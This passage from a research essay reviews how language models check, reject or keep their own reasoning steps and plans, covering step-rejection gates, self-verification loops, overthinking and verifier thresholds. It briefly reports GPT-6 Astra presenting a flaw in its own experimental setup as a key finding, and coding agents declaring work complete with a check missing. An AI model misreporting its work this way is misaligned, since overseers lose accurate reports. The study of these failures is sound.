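| Random rejection | 54.5% (1.14) | 20.9% (1.26) | 60.3% (1.14) |
| LATTS | 56.2% (1.14) | 24.8% (1.12) | 56.3% (1.11) |
| Self-Step Rejection | 64.6% (1.21) | 30.5% (1.40) | 66.8% (1.28) |
| Majority vote of eight | 62.4% (8.11) | 30.2% (8.06) | 70.6% (7.34) |

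Self-Step Rejection scored 5.4 to 10.1 points higher than a single attempt and used 21% to 40% more tokens. The best method based on complete solutions scored another 0.5 to 3.8 points higher, depending on the model, but used more than seven times as many tokens as a single attempt.

Random rejection discards steps without regard to their content, so the replacements come from the same distribution and average accuracy shouldn't change. In the table it changed by 0, −4.2 and +3.6 points, which gives an idea of the noise. This may be partly because random rejection and LATTS ran on fewer problems. All of their scores on the two 100-problem OlymMATH sets are multiples of one thirtieth, which would be unlikely unless they used 30 problems from each. The 10-point gains are well above this noise, but the 5.4-point gain on the weakest model is less certain.

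LATTS performed poorly in Xiong and colleagues' tests, although Uscidda and colleagues had reported large gains. Its verifier scores each step from 0 to 1, and the system accepts a step if the score passes either a fixed threshold or a randomly drawn one, with up to 32 attempts per step. Uscidda and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter verifier with generators of 1 and 3 billion parameters. When the generator is itself a strong reasoner of 8 to 20 billion parameters, such a verifier may add little information that the generator lacks. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, using a step verifier to choose among eight complete solutions also added almost nothing for Qwen3-14B (54.6% against 54.5%). The poor results for LATTS probably have more to do with how well the verifier distinguishes good steps from bad ones than with the idea of rejecting steps.

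### How strict the gate should be

Most candidates didn't need rejecting. In one test, Xiong and colleagues sampled 27 candidate openings from the same point and ran 16 continuations from each. The median recoverability was 0.94, and only two candidates were at or below 0.5. Across five benchmarks, 6% to 11.5% of candidates were significantly worse than the best alternative from the same point. The figure for Qwen3-14B was 11%, with a confidence interval of 3% to 21%.

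The best rejection rate was nevertheless higher than the share of clearly bad candidates. Xiong and colleagues recalibrated η for a range of targets on Qwen3-14B:

| Target rejection rate | Accuracy | Tokens relative to single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 60.3% | 1.07 |
| 12.5% | 62.1% | 1.14 |
| 17.8% | 64.6% | 1.21 |
| 22.0% | 64.6% | 1.27 |
| 30.0% | 64.7% | 1.37 |

At the 17.8% setting, the gate actually rejected 21% of candidates. If 11% were clearly bad, about half of the rejected candidates must not have been, even if the gate caught every bad one. This did no visible harm, because a false rejection meant rewriting only one step, and the replacement was usually fine. Settings above 17.8% used more tokens without improving accuracy. A developer who wants to save tokens might prefer the 7.5% setting, which gives more than half of the accuracy gain for a third of the extra tokens.

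Other accept-or-resample systems show a similar leveling-off, with exceptions that depend on what happens to the finished solutions. Fadeeva and colleagues accept a step with probability wᵅ, where w combines their two scores, so a higher exponent α makes the system stricter. Accuracy rose from 59.5% at α = 1 to 63.1% at α = 10, then slipped to 62.5% at α = 20. They allowed only five candidates per step, and even at the most lenient setting the system ran out of attempts at 46% of steps. It then chose randomly among the rejected candidates, favoring those with higher scores, so many steps were selected by this fallback rule.

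Uscidda and colleagues found that a single solution on ordinary competition problems kept getting more accurate as they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. When they combined many solutions by weighted vote, a looser threshold did better, apparently because it produced more varied solutions. On 90 harder AIME problems, the strictest threshold remained best however many solutions they combined. When every candidate failed, going back one step and rewriting it gave the best balance of accuracy and tokens, ahead of restarting the whole solution. Self-Step Rejection lacks this option, which might help where its rejections cluster.

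Rejecting steps strictly is more dangerous when the verifier that scores them is unreliable. In experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues, a beam search that always kept the partial solutions with the highest step scores solved 44.8% of a set of science questions, while a single unchecked attempt solved 56.0%. The verifier was trained on math problems, and always keeping the solutions it scored highest amplified its mistakes.

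The length of a step mattered at least as much as the rejection rate. At the same target of 17.8%, Qwen3-14B scored 54.7% with steps of 256 tokens and 54.4% with steps of 512, no better than a single attempt. Short steps require many more decisions, and the gate probably has less information for each one. With steps of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the model scored 64% to 65%. With 8,192, when a solution had only 2.3 steps on average, it still scored 62.2%. The method therefore still worked when each decision covered close to half of a solution, which is encouraging for using it on plans.

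### How far the result reaches

The three generators are mid-sized open models, and they were not always run at their strongest settings. Xiong and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort, where the gate raised its AIME 2025 score from 70.0% to 78.9%. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), switching from medium to high effort raises the score on the same problems from 72.1% to 91.7%. High effort also uses more tokens, and the study does not show whether the gate would improve the score further at that setting.

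Stronger models would need a different threshold. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists open-weight models that score 97% to 99% on AIME 2026. A gate that still rejected a fifth of their steps on such problems would almost always discard sound work. The same report gives scores of 27% to 47% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, so harder tasks still produce plenty of flawed work to reject.

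Self-Step Rejection has results only on competition math, and those tasks are mostly of other kinds. The labels also require a final answer that a program can check. There is some evidence that the general approach carries over. Fadeeva and colleagues improved accuracy on science, commonsense and logic questions as well as math, though with generators of at most 4 billion parameters. Jeon and colleagues trained a very small network to choose where to cut a failed math solution so that the model could continue from that point. Without retraining, the network also worked for other reasoning models and for graduate-level science questions. Their system chooses the cut after a separate classifier has flagged a finished solution as probably wrong, which is easier than judging each step as the model writes it.

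The generator learns nothing from the gate. The experiment shows that a model's own weights can support a good judge of its steps, given an adapter trained to read out the judgment. It doesn't show that the model would make the same judgment unprompted in its chain of thought. In Theron's experiment, models' stated confidence was close to useless.

Rejecting a step may also leave the plan behind it intact. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that when researchers remove a sentence from a model's reasoning and let the model continue, the same idea often reappears later. Jeon and colleagues inserted words such as "wait," or explicit instructions to try another way, into the middle of failed solutions. The models did about as well as when they continued from the same point without the added text. The same text worked much better as a new message from the user. A model with the wrong plan may need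 such a message, because another draft from the same point is likely to follow the same plan.

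## What it costs to reject sound work

With Self-Step Rejection, a false rejection usually means rewriting only one step. Falsely rejecting a complete answer can do much more harm. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati had a 2023 version of GPT-4 check its own complete answers on problems that a program could grade. On three of the four tasks, the model ended with fewer correct answers than it started with.

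### When GPT-4 checked its own answers

In Game of 24, the model has to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. In graph coloring, it colors the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with misleading names for the moves, such as "feast" and "succumb." After each solution, a separate prompt asked GPT-4 whether the solution was correct. If the answer was no, GPT-4 tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

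| Task | First answer | After self-checking | With a perfect external checker | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 20.7% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97.1% |

Each accuracy figure comes from 100 problems, so the drops of two problems on Game of 24 and four on Mystery Blocksworld could be chance, but the drop on graph coloring is too large for that. GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of the correct colorings and 6.5% of the flawed ones, so its verdicts didn't usefully separate the two (d′ is about −0.2), and its threshold for accepting a coloring was extremely strict (c is about 1.6, compared with −0.1 on Blocksworld). Its criticisms often cited connections that weren't in the graph. On Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equaled 24 and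 marked it wrong anyway.

The design of the loop made these false rejections more harmful. When the rounds ran out, the system submitted the latest attempt, even if GPT-4 had rejected a correct answer earlier. A loop that kept the first answer as a fallback would have lost fewer correct answers. Only 16% of first colorings were correct, and Stechly and colleagues found that later ones were worse. R in the cost rule was therefore high, because the model was unlikely to produce another sound answer.

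Drafting again did not itself cause the problem. When GPT-4 answered the same question up to 15 times without criticism, and a perfect checker recognized any correct answer, it solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems, 40% of the coloring problems, 68% of Blocksworld and 9% of Mystery Blocksworld.

### Checking a plan one action at a time

Blocksworld was the exception, and a later study reported a much larger gain there. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own complete plans before execution. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5% on Blocksworld and from 22.3% to 35.2% on Mystery Blocksworld. When the model checked each Blocksworld plan five times and took a majority vote, accuracy reached 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it achieved with a perfect checker.

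Much of the difference comes from how the model did the check. For every action in the plan, the model was prompted to look up the preconditions (what must be true before the move is possible), check whether they held, and write out the state of the blocks after the move. In one example, step 9 of a plan was to pick up block 2. The model correctly rejected the plan because block 3 was on top of block 2 in the state it had written out.

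Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of this prompt to see which ones mattered. On a set of problems with three to seven blocks, the full prompt raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Removing the rules of the domain lowered this to 74.4%, and removing the three-part procedure as well lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt no longer told the model to verify each action, accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%. With this last prompt, the model made 3.4 calls per problem, compared with 6.1 with the full one, so it was accepting plans sooner, and many of them were flawed. A vague request to check a plan can therefore make a model too lenient, whereas GPT-4's checks of graph colorings were far too strict.

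The notation mattered too. With Stechly and colleagues' critique templates and problems written in plain language, Gemini went from 18.5% to 19.2%. With the same templates, a formal planning notation and room to reason, it went from 39.2% to 65.0%. The two studies also used different models, and Bohnet and colleagues' main experiments included 16 solved examples in the planning prompt. No single change explains the whole gap. Bohnet and colleagues didn't test their method on Game of 24 or graph coloring, so it doesn't challenge GPT-4's results on those tasks.

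With the action-by-action check, false rejections were very rare, and the model's remaining errors were mostly accepting flawed plans. This is encouraging, but Blocksworld suits this check unusually well because it has a written list of preconditions for every action. A coding agent deciding whether to redesign a patch has no such list.

### Losing a correct answer partway through

Reasoning models do much of their checking inside the chain of thought, where there is no verdict to grade. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured what happens there by cutting reasoning traces short:

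1. Let the model write its full trace, and split it at the line breaks.
2. Cut the trace before the first segment and after every later one. At each cut, add a sentence in which the model announces that it suddenly has the answer, so that it has to give one.
3. Find the earliest cut at which this forced answer is correct.
4. Compare it with the answer the model gives at the end of the full trace.

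If the final answer is also correct, everything after the earliest correct cut is *verbose overthinking*, which wastes effort but does no harm. If the final answer is wrong, the model has lost a correct answer, which Caldarella and colleagues call *harmful overthinking*. The harmful rate is the share of all questions on which this happens.

For five models that reason about images as well as text, the harmful rate ranged from about 4% to 23%, depending on the model and benchmark. It was higher for two language-only models, which answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competition math problems (AIME 2025):

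| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopping at the first correct answer | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The gap between the full trace and the first correct answer is the same quantity as the harmful rate, because stopping at the first correct answer rescues exactly those questions on which the model had a correct answer and lost it. The AIME figures may also rest on very few problems. Every figure for Qwen3 is a multiple of one twelfth and every figure for InternS1 is a multiple of one eighteenth, which would be unlikely unless the samples had only about 12 and 18 problems.

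Some of the lost answers are clear cases of a model rejecting sound work. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, even though it explained that herring would increase. In the image models' traces, a judge model attributed most losses to faulty logic or misreading the picture, and fewer to arithmetic.

Harmful overthinking includes more than false rejection, though. A model that gives the right answer when interrupted may not have proposed it before then or have any reason to prefer it, so ending on a different answer wouldn't necessarily mean rejecting sound work.

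### Whether the early answers were luck

Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could use the first-correct rule in practice, because it needs the answer key. Relying on the key is also a problem for the measurement, because the rule accepts any correct answer along the way, including a lucky one.

Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and guesses at random at each of five cuts, with the fifth guess as its final answer. That answer is wrong 75% of the time, and in 68% of those cases at least one of the four earlier guesses was right. The harmful rate would therefore be 51%, even though the model never had a reason for any of its answers. GPQA questions also have four options, so luck could account for much of the 20–22% harmful rate on them.

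Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should then produce more harmful overthinking on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, where a blind guess is rarely right. They found the opposite among the image models, with rates of 0.11 on multiple-choice questions and 0.24 on free-form ones. This is a reasonable argument that luck isn't the whole explanation, but the comparison pools different benchmarks. The free-form questions come mainly from math benchmarks, which include the hardest in the study, and a model that gets more questions wrong has more opportunities to lose a correct answer. Asking the same questions in both formats would be a better test.

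The AIME results are harder to explain by luck, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Qwen3's first correct answer came after about 30 segments on average, and 30 independent blind guesses would include the right number only 3% of the time. The sample is small, and a forced answer can still be an educated guess, but chance alone doesn't seem to explain the results.

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, had GPT-5 read failed traces instead of forcing the model to answer. GPT-5 counted the traces in which the model had reached the correct solution and then abandoned it. A small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters failed 72 of 500 math problems, and it had abandoned a correct solution in 19 of those failures. That is about 4% of all problems, far below the rates for the language-only models above. These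 problems were easier, which explains part of the difference, but forced answers probably also overstate how often a model has found the solution.

The same model abandoned many more correct answers after compression. When Lotfi and colleagues stored its weights at 3-bit precision, it failed 265 problems, though it had reached the correct solution in 139 of them. They lowered the probability of 50 words that signal doubt or a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively." This cut the number of abandoned answers by up to 58% and raised accuracy by up to 14 points. Lowering the probability of random words had no such effect. In this compressed model, at least, the doubts seem to have caused some of the failures.

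### Effort spent after the answer

Most excess reasoning wastes only time and tokens. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) also made models answer from partial reasoning traces, but looked for the first answer that matched the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. Across five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after that first match.

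Not all of those tokens are wasted, because the forced answer may change and change back, and the model can't predict its final answer. Min and colleagues tested two rules for stopping early. One stopped when the model's confidence in its forced answer was high, and the other when the model gave the same answer three times in a row. Under the first rule, 44% of stops gave a wrong answer, and the full trace would have reached the correct one in 42% of those cases. Under the second, the figures were 64% and 55%, so roughly a third of all its stops gave a wrong answer that the full trace would have corrected.

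Caldarella and colleagues saw a smaller loss from a similar rule. Stopping after five unchanged answers cut the average trace from 17.2 segments to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. They also report that it raised the harmful rate from 10.1% to 18.4%, which is harder to interpret than the drop in accuracy. Accuracy and the harmful rate add up to the share of questions on which a correct answer ever appeared. That share rises from 76.6% to 82.7% here, but cutting a trace short can't increase it, so the two harmful rates probably don't come from the same traces or use the same definition.

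Min and colleagues did better by waiting until the reasoning became repetitive. A small model compares each new step with the previous one, and when a step adds nothing new, the system prompts for a trial answer. It stops if the answer has high confidence and stays the same at the next repetitive step. This saved 26.2% of tokens on average with no loss of accuracy. So about half of the tokens generated after the answer first appeared could be avoided without knowing the correct answer.

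One kind of excess reasoning is rechecking work that was already right. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to label individual reasoning steps in four models' math solutions. Often a third or more of the steps were reflective, meaning the model commented on its own reasoning. Long and colleagues divided these steps into "rechecks," which verify an earlier result, and "rethinks," which change the approach. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. Among the harder math sets they compared, reflection was most common on the easiest, MATH-500, where it was presumably least needed.

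The labeling instructions count a recheck as "confirmed" both when it correctly finds nothing wrong and when it misses a real error, so the label doesn't establish that the earlier result was right. A check that usually finds nothing can still be useful. If one recheck in ten catches an error that would have ruined the solution, that may justify the tokens used on the other nine.

Long and colleagues tested this by suppressing rechecks. Their system stores 10,000 past rechecks, each labeled necessary or unnecessary. When the model starts a new one, the system finds the 30 most similar cases. If more than 80% of them were unnecessary, it inserts a sentence saying that the result needs no further checking and that the model should move on. The wording matters, since a bare "no need to check" sometimes led the model to check repeatedly. The system doesn't suppress rethinks, so the results concern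 checks on individual steps and don't show the downside of reconsidering a plan.

| Model | Tokens, selective | Accuracy, selective | Tokens, all suppressed | Accuracy, all suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −8.6% | +0.5 points | −11.4% | −1.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −7.8% | −0.9 points | −11.0% | −2.5 points |
| QwQ-32B | −8.9% | +0.6 points | −12.7% | −1.7 points |

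The selective method saved at most 16.8% of tokens on any benchmark. The 20.3% in the paper's abstract matches the version that suppresses every recheck. The selective method's small changes in accuracy could easily be noise, so it saved tokens with almost no loss. The rechecks it kept were more valuable, since suppressing them too saved only another 3% to 4% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.3 points.

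## Why models accept their own mistakes

A recheck that confirms an earlier result may have missed a real error. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case from Epoch AI, a research group that tested models on tasks from its own work. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. This flaw in the setup affected everything built on it, and GPT-6 Astra presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

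### Building on an error

A language model writes each token (a word or part of one) based on all the text before it, including any flawed step it has kept. A continuation that assumes the step is correct usually fits that text better than one that reverses it, unless something in the text already suggests a problem.

Theron's experiment with stated confidence shows that some models rarely recover from their own mistakes. It used math problems that each model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and a stronger model located the first wrong step in each solution. Of 2,017 solutions with a wrong step, only 231, or 11%, still reached the correct answer. The models could solve these problems, so a lack of ability doesn't fully explain the low recovery rate.

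Models also seem to get stuck on whole plans. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, studied research agents that repeatedly propose a solution, test it and use the result to choose the next one. Separate runs of the same agent on the same task often leveled off at very different scores, each exploring its own small set of ideas. Papailiopoulos proposes periodically splitting the agent into parallel copies that keep its files but start with an empty chat history, then continuing from the best copy. Across 13 long tasks, this raised the average normalized score by 66% over a single run and by 44% over the best of several separate runs with the same total computation. Some of that gain may come from selecting the best candidate repeatedly instead of once at the end, but the result suggests that an agent's own history can keep it on a poor plan.

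Checking a step with an empty history doesn't help when the model would make the same mistake again. Some flaws are slips, such as a miscopied digit, and a second look has a good chance of catching them. Others come from a false belief, such as one about when a theorem applies. A self-check relies on the same belief, so the flawed step looks plausible both times.

### How much weak checkers let through

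*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of this for difficult reasoning. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 problems, most of them requiring a proof, from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labeling all 1,860 steps and marked 780 as flawed. Then 29 models judged the same steps. The table shows six of these models, with discrimination (d′) and the threshold (c) calculated from their acceptance rates.

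| Checker | Sound steps accepted | Flawed steps accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 21.4% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.2% | 63.2% | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 89.9% | 0.9 | −1.7 |

The weakest checkers marked nearly every step as correct. Pandit and colleagues conclude that these checkers can't catch errors. This is partly right, since d′, which measures how well a checker distinguishes sound steps from flawed ones, falls toward the bottom of the table. But the checkers there also have a much looser threshold for accepting a step. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished sound steps from flawed ones almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet it accepted more than twice as many flawed steps, mostly because its threshold was looser.

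The mistakes that models missed were typically gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one value. Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

The labeling rule makes these misses look more frequent. A step counted as flawed if it relied on an earlier error, even when its own logic was fine, so a checker that missed the first error would probably approve the steps that followed and lose credit for each one. The checkers did better when judged on complete solutions, where flagging any one step was enough to reject the whole solution. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 59%. But when prompted to name the first flawed step, GPT-5 was right in only 63% of flawed solutions and Claude Sonnet 4 in only 26%. A model that detects a flaw in its plan but can't locate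 the first error can't determine how much of the plan to discard.

When gpt-oss-20b checked steps at low reasoning effort, a majority vote over up to 16 of its verdicts was hardly better than a single verdict, presumably because the verdicts mostly missed the same errors. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. The score averages the share of sound steps accepted and the share of flawed steps rejected, and penalizes imbalance between the two.

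### Judging their own proofs

Pandit and colleagues also compared how the three models judged their own steps with how they judged each other's. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own sound steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the errors in its own work than in the other models' work. This may reflect a bias toward its own reasoning, but GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's work, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and its errors were the easiest for all three models to catch.

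All three models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had gotten right. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving, but even a weak ability to spot errors is enough to produce this result. A model that accepted every step would already judge correctly the same share of steps as it had gotten right.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones, so these acceptance rates may not hold for current models. The comparison would be just as ambiguous with newer models, because a model's most convincing errors may convince every checker.

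### Separating own errors from convincing ones

To tell the two apart, every model has to judge the same wrong answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Verification Mirage* (2026) with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. They collected wrong answers from all six on five datasets, then had each model judge them in a fresh context, with the same prompt and no indication of which model had written them. Each item judged was a complete short answer.

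They analyzed the verdicts with a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that allows for differences between groups of observations. In outline, for a wrong answer,

log-odds of acceptance = v + g + s.

Here v is how permissive the checker is in general, and g is how convincing the generator's wrong answers are, whoever checks them. The last term, s, applies only when the checker and the generator are the same model. The own-error effect is the odds ratio eˢ, and a value above 1 means the model accepts its own errors more readily than v and g would predict.

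Suppose a model accepts 80% of its own wrong answers and 50% of another model's. Its odds of accepting a wrong answer are 4 to 1 for its own and 1 to 1 for the other model's, so the odds ratio is 4. If other checkers also have twice the odds of accepting the first model's errors as the second's, a factor of 2 comes from how convincing those errors are, and the remaining factor of 2 is the own-error effect.

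The six adjusted odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, all clearly above 1. A model that would accept a comparable error from another model half the time would therefore accept its own between 70% and 90% of the time. General leniency can't explain this large effect, because the odds ratios were already adjusted for it.

A model can accept its own mistakes without favoring its own work. Its answer is roughly what it rates most likely given the image, and checking that answer means answering nearly the same question again. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem afresh, it made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. Since the model couldn't see its earlier answer, a shared misreading of the image is a more natural explanation than favoring its own work.

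Solving the problem again was a worse way to check answers than asking the model directly whether they were correct. Averaged over the five datasets, re-solving accepted about 90% of wrong answers, compared with about 73% for the direct self-check. When re-solving accepted a wrong answer, the two attempts agreed because the model had made the same mistake twice, so their agreement was not evidence that the answer was right.

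Jin and colleagues also replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset. About 66% of the false acceptances remained after the change, as did 70% of the correct ones. Some replacement images presumably had the same answer as the original. Still, the verdicts seem to have depended more on whether an answer sounded plausible than on whether the image shown supported it.

These errors also persisted when the models used their own verdicts as feedback to revise their answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the models, and at most 6% became right. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

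Medical images are an unfavorable case, since five of the models tested had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 points lower on samples from general image benchmarks. The own-error effect may also differ in size for larger models, or for plans, which give a checker more places to find something wrong.

### Noticing an error while making it

A separate check at least lets the model review its work from outside. In Theron's experiment on single steps, the models instead had to notice errors as they made them. They stated one confidence figure for the latest step and another for the solution so far.

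The models' confidence in the solution so far hardly changed at the first error. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of first errors, compared with 4.1% of sound steps at the same positions. For the other three models, it fell that much at fewer than 2% of errors. For Phi-4, the largest of the four, it never did so in 57 errors.

The models had more trouble detecting their errors than repairing them, and could often correct a mistake when warned. When Theron inserted low confidence figures after wrong steps, all four models gave more correct final answers, with gains of between 3.7 and 22.5 points.

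The cost rule shows how good the detection would need to be. For Llama, a warning gained 15.9 points after a flawed step and lost 22.8 after a sound one. Warning the model therefore pays only if the chance that the step is flawed exceeds

22.8/(22.8 + 15.9) ≈ 59%.

A model's stated confidence is about twice as likely to fall by ten points at an error as at a sound step. That fall alone would justify rejecting a step only if at least 40% of all steps in that position were flawed, whether or not confidence fell. Even then, relying on it would miss more than nine in ten errors.

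All four models are instruction-tuned, date from 2024, and lack the long reasoning of current systems. These four may also have had more information than their stated confidence showed, as the judges trained by Davidov and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues suggest.

### What current models still accept

Much stronger models still keep work they should have improved. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on Epoch's own tasks and graded the finished work by the standard Epoch applies to employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. In research tasks they relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

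The rules of the tests don't fully explain the first of these findings. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October round, each model had one attempt per task and no human help, but had its own workspace. It could presumably have drafted something there and started over. A strong planner is sometimes right to keep its first draft, but here the finished work fell short of the standard, so keeping the draft was usually a false acceptance.

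Models' preference for their own output is harder to interpret. A model might prefer anything written in the style of an AI model, or fail to see what makes the human version better. Separating these possibilities would require a comparison like Jin and colleagues', in which every model judges the same pieces of work. The result shows that current models can misjudge their own finished work, but not how much of that is due to authorship.

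Whether a model catches a flaw also depends on how visible the flaw is. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, researchers took a finished reorganization of real code and removed one check on the program's behavior. They then gave coding agents the code and the log of the session that had supposedly written and approved it. When the logged session had only moved code to new files, the old and new versions appeared side by side in the log, and the agents restored the missing check in all 36 sessions. When the logged session had rewritten 2,782 lines, agents built on 12 different models restored the check in only 8 of 74 sessions, and they often declared the work complete.

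Size was probably not the only reason. In a different rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule, the agents restored the missing rule in all 11 sessions. An agent can easily spot a missing line by comparing the new code with the old line by line, but after a redesign it first has to work out what the program was supposed to do. The experiment did not isolate this factor or establish whether agents trust their own earlier approval more than a teammate's.

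### Whether a stricter threshold would help

Making a model stricter helps it catch more of its own slips but does much less for misconceptions. A plan based on a false belief looks sound to the checker, so any rule that rejects more of these plans will also reject more sound ones.

Take the earlier example of 100 plans, 70 of them sound and 30 flawed. Suppose that half of the flawed plans contain slips and half rest on misconceptions, and that the checker suspects the misconceived plans only as often as the sound ones. With invented numbers:

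| Rule | Sound plans discarded (of 70) | Slips discarded (of 15) | Misconceptions discarded (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Strict | 20 | 14 | 4 |

The strict rule discards 20 more plans than the lenient one, and 15 of those are sound. The share of accepted plans with a flaw falls only from 21% to 19%. The lenient rule has already removed most of the slips, so under the strict rule the model is mainly choosing among plans that it can't tell apart.

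Real checkers lie between the two extremes. If the signal detection curves hold beyond the points Pandit and colleagues measured, Claude Sonnet 4 could have caught as many flawed steps as GPT-5 by rejecting about 16% of sound steps, up from 2.5%. That might be worthwhile when accepting a flawed step would do serious harm. GPT-4.1 would have had to reject about 41% to catch as many, while GPT-5 itself rejected under 6%. A stricter setting would therefore have been a reasonable fix for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-4.1 needed a check that was better at telling flawed steps from sound ones.

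One way to improve the check is to make it look for something specific. The method that Jin and colleagues propose, called MirageCheck, re-examines every answer that the model has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and the difference between the two becomes a narrow question about the image.
2. A fresh copy of the model answers that narrow question without seeing either answer.
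3. The model decides which of the two answers this observation supports, and keeps the first one only if the observation favors it.

On average, false acceptances fell from about 73% to 40%. Much of that drop came from added strictness, since the method can only turn acceptances into rejections. The reported averages imply that the share of correct answers accepted also fell, from about 84% to 62%. These changes correspond to a rise in discrimination (d′) from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 and in strictness (c) from −0.8 to about 0. The ordinary check, tightened to the same false acceptance rate, would have accepted only about 55% of correct answers, so the more specific question improved discrimination a little.

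Better rejection didn't lead to better answers either. In the five-round loop, the model falsely accepted 88% of initially wrong answers at some point, and MirageCheck cut that share to 43%. Yet accuracy ended at 41.3%, compared with 41.2% before any revision. The method prevented the losses that the ordinary self-check had caused, but after rejecting a wrong answer, the models mostly failed to find a right one.

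## How the right threshold changes as models become more capable

A model more capable than the six Jin and colleagues tested would more often find a right answer after rejecting a wrong one, which is a reason for it to be stricter. But it also makes fewer mistakes, its mistakes are harder to see, and people give it larger tasks. These changes don't all move the right threshold in the same direction.

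### Four effects of capability

In the signal detection rule, the evidence needed to reject a plan is (R/A) × (1 − b)/b, where b is the base rate of flawed plans and R and A are the losses from a false rejection and a false acceptance. The table starts from the earlier case, where b is 40% and A is four times R, then shows the model becoming more capable, one change at a time. The ratio of 10 roughly matches the strong planner's in the optimal-search example, and the other figures are invented.

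| | Flawed plans | A/R | Evidence needed to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40% | 4 | 0.38 |
| Fewer flawed plans | 5% | 4 | 4.75 |
| Better replacements as well | 5% | 10 | 1.9 |
| Higher stakes as well | 5% | 40 | 0.48 |

When fewer plans are flawed, the right threshold is much more lenient. Better replacements make it stricter because they lower R, and so do larger tasks if a flawed plan can now ruin more work. With these numbers the changes nearly cancel, so the more capable model should be about as strict as the weaker one.

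When flaws are harder to detect, the threshold stays the same, but a check's result is weaker evidence. A check that wrongly rejects 10% of sound plans and catches 70% of flawed ones is seven times as likely to reject a flawed plan as a sound one. If it catches only 20% of flawed plans, the ratio falls to two. At a threshold of 4.75, the model should act on a rejection if the catch rate is 70% and ignore it if the rate is 20%. At a threshold of 0.48, a plan is too risky to carry out even if it passes the check with the 20% catch rate, because flawed plans pass that check almost as often as sound ones.

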